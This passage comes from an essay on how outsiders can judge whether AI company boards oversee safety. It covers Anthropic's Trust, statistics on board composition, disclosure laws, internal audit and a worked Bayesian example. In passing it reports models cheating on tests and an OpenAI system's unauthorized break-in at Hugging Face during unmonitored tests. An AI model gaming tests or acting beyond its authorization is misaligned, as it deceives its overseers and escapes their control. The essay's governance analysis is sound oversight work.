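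Anthropic formally responds to doubts about the Trust by saying that the Trust is financially disinterested and can elect and remove a majority of the board, and that an experiment of this kind must be open to correction. In a long reply to Calvin in October 2026, Amodei defended the company's overall record and listed decisions that he said had cost it a lot commercially, including supporting a California AI safety law, blocking many biology questions, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He also defended the new safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

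These sacrifices are better evidence of care than a list of trustees, because a careless company would have had less reason to make them. Mowshowitz agrees that they were expensive, though he suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. But they are mostly evidence about Amodei and his colleagues. If a company behaves well because its founders want it to, we can't tell whether the Trust could make it do so if they changed their minds. The Trust was designed for that situation but has not publicly faced it.

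### How little five companies can show

Only OpenAI scores above zero in the table, so no result could have been convincing. OpenAI came second on the Index. If the companies' order were random, it would come first one time in five and second or better two times in five. In the cheating comparison, it came first among the four companies with figures, which would happen by chance one time in four.

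A small change to the scoring rule also changes the result. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings match exactly, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between the June scores and the Index's overall grades is 0.35. Giving Amodei a point, on the grounds that an executive's expertise also informs the board, raises it to 0.78. Even then, chance alone would put the two companies with points in the top two places one time in ten.

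Adding two comparable companies with distinct scores would help only a little. For n companies without ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a company's ranks in the two orderings. Seven companies can be ranked in 5,040 different orders. The correlation with a fixed ordering is at least 0.786 in 121 of them, and −0.786 or lower in another 121. Together these are 4.8% of all the orders, just under the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. At the next value down, 0.75, the share exceeds 5%, so a correlation among seven companies has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant.

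Directors could rarely have an effect that strong, because so much else influences safety. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of seven companies would detect it only about one time in six. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 30 companies, and there aren't 30 frontier AI developers.

Studying more companies wouldn't rule out other causes. Founders who worry about AI may hire safety researchers, publish more and set up unusual oversight bodies, so their beliefs could produce both the oversight structure and the good safety grades.

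The companies' finances and legal duties differ too. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion in October, enough to pay for a great deal of testing. Alphabet and Meta earn large profits from advertising but rank lower, so money can't be the whole explanation. Only OpenAI has made detailed safety commitments to two attorneys general. The legal differences would be even larger if the comparison included the Index's three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute thinks their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation and not the companies' own leadership on safety.

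### What a handful of cases can establish

Anthropic leads its rivals on the Index without an outside safety specialist on its board. Its grade is only a C+, and METR found serious gaps in its evidence. Still, however few companies there are, this one case is enough to show that a company with a board score of zero does not necessarily have a poor safety record by the industry's standards.

Having specialists on the board also doesn't guarantee that a company's record will improve. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the Index, while Kolter and Nakasone were both on its board. Part of this drop could reflect changes to the Index, which gained a reviewer and two new indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use. Meta's grade rose from D to D+ over the same period. The institute mainly praised Meta for a more detailed safety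 framework and for rewarding people who report flaws, and a company can do both without a specialist on its board.

In the cheating comparison, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, although the same Alphabet board oversees both. This is the clearest reason to look beyond the board for causes. Differences in the models' design, training or release date must explain most of the gap, which is large enough to hide any effect Alphabet's directors had on cheating.

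Competition also seems to affect companies whether or not they have safety experts on their boards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous limit. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Expert directors might have opposed these changes and lost, or they might have agreed with them, believing that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful company.

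## What would tell an outsider more than the names on the board?

An outsider can learn more about how carefully a company behaves from how its board works than from a list of directors, which is a poor guide. Useful details include whether the board has stopped a launch and who gives it information. Most of this is still hidden, but new laws and stock-market rules have made some of it public.

### Eight signs of a working board

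SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules and a report on each new model. A listed company sends its shareholders a proxy statement before the annual meeting, and files a Form 8-K with the SEC when something important happens between its regular reports.

| What to look for | Why it is hard to fake | What an outsider can see today |
|---|---|---|
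| The board has used its veto | The company loses time or sales, and customers notice a late launch | Rarely anything. Zico Kolter's court testimony revealed two requested delays at OpenAI, but not which models |
| Directors question staff and read raw test results | Managers lose control of what the board hears | The right, if the company publishes the committee's mandate. Minutes that would show its use are private |
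| The committee has its own staff and budget | Salaries recur every year, and the staff are real people whom outsiders can look up | Some of it, through staff pages, job advertisements and, for the OpenAI Foundation, a charity's public tax return |
| Directors put in many hours | Eminent people have little time to spare, although they can exaggerate their hours | Meeting counts in proxy statements. A charity's tax return estimates each director's weekly hours |
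| Staff use protected channels for warnings | Employees won't use a channel they don't trust | The policy, but not its use. California will report combined figures from January 2027 |
| The board publishes reasons for its decisions | Later events can prove the reasons wrong | Occasionally, in company announcements, which usually give management's reasons |
| Outside auditors report to the board | Auditors risk their own reputations, and managers can't soften the findings first | The evaluators' names, in reports on new models. Contracts that say who gets the findings are private |
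| Directors resign or dissent in public | A director gives up a valuable seat, and the company can't take the words back | At listed companies, a Form 8-K if a director leaves over a disagreement. Elsewhere, only what the director chooses to say |

A veto is the best of these signs if it delayed a product the company wanted to launch. It means much less if the product wasn't ready anyway. A veto that has never been used is little evidence either way. The hours directors spend on risk are the weakest sign, since Silicon Valley Bank failed despite having a busy risk committee.

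A public resignation can warn outsiders years ahead. Two directors left Massey Energy's board in protest about three years before the mine explosion. But Theranos was a private company, so it didn't have to tell anyone why Avie Tevanian had left its board.

### What California makes public

SB 53 applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have revenues above $500 million a year. According to the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish, follow and annually review a safety framework that describes their internal governance practices. With each new model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but they generally have to describe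 what kind of information they removed and why.

The law doesn't require a company to have a safety committee, or to say who can stop a release or whether anyone ever has. A company could probably meet the governance requirement with a few sentences about senior leaders reviewing each launch.

Companies cannot legally make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own frameworks. This makes the documents more believable than ordinary publicity. But legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For Anthropic, $1 million is less than 0.001% of the cash it was estimated to hold in October 2026, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

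The law does more to inform directors. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share those reports with directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with a director whom it accuses of wrongdoing. Warnings can therefore reach the board without an executive deciding to pass them on, but the process is slow. OpenAI staff first saw the unauthorized activity about eight weeks before the July alert. If someone there had filed an anonymous report at that point, a quarterly update would have had roughly a 60% chance of reaching the directors before the alert.

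Only employees whose job includes assessing or managing these risks can use the anonymous channel. Late changes to the bill removed protection for contractors, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes those changes for narrowing who is eligible. An engineer on a product team who happens to discover a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

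The public sees little of what AI companies tell the state of California. Under the state's AI safety law, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but those reports are exempt from public records requests. So are the companies' summaries of risks from models that only their own staff use. A loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has called it a mistake that the law didn't cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

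An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The final law dropped that requirement. California has since passed a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and a register of AI auditors that starts in 2029, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification and on auditors who would work inside the companies.

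### European reports, stock-market filings and risk reports

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, and this report is the document most likely to reveal what a board did about a launch. It has to explain why the risk is acceptable, how the company decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office receives it with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary of the risks and safeguards, which doesn't have to explain how the company reached its decision.

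The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these rules. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to satisfy the regulator in some other way.

Stock-market filings contain more about directors and less about models. A listed American company must describe its board's role in overseeing risk, say how often the board met and name any director who missed more than a quarter of the meetings. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must describe the disagreement within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX file these documents, and Anthropic began filing them in November 2026. OpenAI is still private. The resignation rule doesn't cover Anthropic's trustees, who could leave in protest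 without the company having to explain why.

Companies write their filings for investors, and an impressive description of a safety committee, like the one in Massey's proxy statement, may reveal little about what the committee does. A company doesn't have to disclose that its safety committee delayed a product unless the delay matters to investors.

The companies' own risk reports have the most technical detail, and embarrassing admissions, such as Anthropic's about its biological weapons filters, make them more credible. But these reports mostly cover models and safeguards. A reader who wants to know whether the board matters would learn more from knowing which directors or trustees read the draft, what they asked to change, and whether outside reviewers briefed them without managers present. A company could publish this in half a page without revealing technical secrets.

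### Three lines of defense

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". The teams that do the work manage its risks, a separate risk function advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, adapted this model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

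For the unmonitored tests that led to OpenAI's July incident, the first line would be the research team running each test, which would be responsible for monitoring it. The second line would be a risk team, which would write the rule that every such test needs a monitor, help the researchers follow it and object when they didn't. The third line would be auditors, who would check a sample of recent tests and tell the board which ones had run without a monitor, so the directors wouldn't have to think to ask.

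The EU's Code divides responsibility in a similar way. It makes the executives who run research and products responsible for risk, and it assigns monitoring to an executive who doesn't run them and oversight to a board committee or another independent body. Another person, such as a head of internal audit, assures the overseeing body that the system works. The Code presumes that a company organized this way has met its duty to allocate responsibility, but it allows other arrangements.

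Internal audit deals most directly with the problem of filtered information. As Schuett explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and a head of audit tells it how far to trust that assessment. Auditors can sit in on meetings, interview staff and check whether a company follows its safety framework. They can also take reports from whistleblowers, who may trust auditors more than they trust managers. In a 2024 update to the paper, Schuett found no public sign of an internal audit function at any frontier AI developer.

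Large technology companies have internal audit teams, as their stock-market filings show. But Schuett found that these teams often neglected the risks that AI poses to society, so outsiders can learn little about AI safety from a filing that mentions internal audit.

There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organization used the model, but that figure excludes people who had never heard of it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. Some evidence supports internal audit alone. At multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger drop in risk than managers of other units did. That survey had only 37 respondents, and it measured opinions about risk rather than accidents.

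### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Auditors take up researchers' time and can delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release, and Schuett thinks an internal audit might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the company's methods. Frontier models come out about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, so a company that audited its model tests once a year could release three models between audits.

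The cost of an audit depends heavily on what the auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the models themselves, of the systems around them (such as monitoring and access controls) and of governance, including who can approve or override a decision. Audits of models need scarce specialists, interfere most with launches and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Audits of governance are the cheapest and their results last longest, so cost is a weak excuse for not checking whether a safety committee's veto works.

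Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Auditors may need to see code, test records and unreleased models, and each person with access could leak them. Employees are easier to control than an outside firm, but their careers depend on the company. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an in-house head of audit with outside specialists, who would see only what their task required. This protects the company's secrets but doesn't tell the public what the auditors found. The company could still publish the subject and date of each audit, the number of serious findings and how many it had fixed.

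Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Few people know both auditing and AI, and an auditor who can't judge a test may check only that somebody signed the form. Managers can also win auditors over informally. Schuett also quotes earlier critics who worry that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is."

An audit function can also exist only for show. Schuett expects that the first frontier developer with one will get most of the good publicity, which gives a careless company a reason to set up a weak one. Outsiders should ask the same questions about a head of audit as about a famous director, including whether this person meets the directors without executives in the room, whether management can dismiss them, and whether one of their findings has ever delayed anything. Schuett doesn't think these limitations outweigh the benefits, and that seems right as long as nobody treats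 the existence of an audit team as proof that it works.

### Two imaginary companies

Northgate's safety committee has a famous chair, a retired general who once ran a cyber command. The committee's published mandate lets it advise the chief executive but not stop anything. Executives brief it four times a year, and it has no staff or auditor.

Tarn's directors are little known outside the industry. The board's safety committee can block a launch, and in March it held back a model for six weeks because some internal tests had run without monitoring. The committee published a one-page explanation. Tarn's head of internal audit, who found the problem, reports to the committee.

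The percentages in the table are invented. Suppose a reader starts by giving each company a 50% chance of being careful. Each factor is the percentage of careful companies that share a fact, divided by the percentage of careless companies that share it. This form of Bayes' rule makes it easy to combine several facts. For example, having a general on the board counts for 60/50 = 1.2, and not having one counts for 40/50 = 0.8.

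| Fact | Careful companies | Careless companies | Factor for Northgate | Factor for Tarn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous general | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Veto that the board has used | 40% | 10% | 0.67 | 4 |
| Auditor who reports to the board | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 2 |

The odds start at 1 to 1. Multiplying the factors gives Northgate odds of about 0.53 to 1, or a 35% chance of being careful. Tarn's odds are 6.4 to 1, or about an 86% chance. Northgate's general raises its odds a little, but the missing veto and auditor lower them by more.

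These results are too certain because the facts are correlated. A company that gives its board a veto is also more likely to hire an auditor, so knowing whether it has an auditor adds less information than is assumed in the table. If it added none, Northgate would be at 44% and Tarn at 76%.

Northgate isn't necessarily reckless. Its founders may be cautious enough without a committee to restrain them, and the general may have improved its defenses against hackers. Readers who care mainly about the theft of models should give the general's appointment more weight. On other risks, Northgate has offered almost no evidence that its committee matters, and the first thing to ask for is an example of advice that the chief executive followed despite disliking it.

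Tarn's good score depends mostly on the delay in March. If the model was late anyway, Tarn may have given up nothing by waiting six weeks, and many careless companies could show a similar delay. If 30% of careless companies would show one, rather than 10%, the factor falls from 4 to 1.33 and Tarn's chance of being careful falls from 86% to 68%. The reader should therefore check whether Tarn had already announced a launch date, whether a rival released something during the six weeks, and whether the auditor confirmed that the monitoring worked before the launch.
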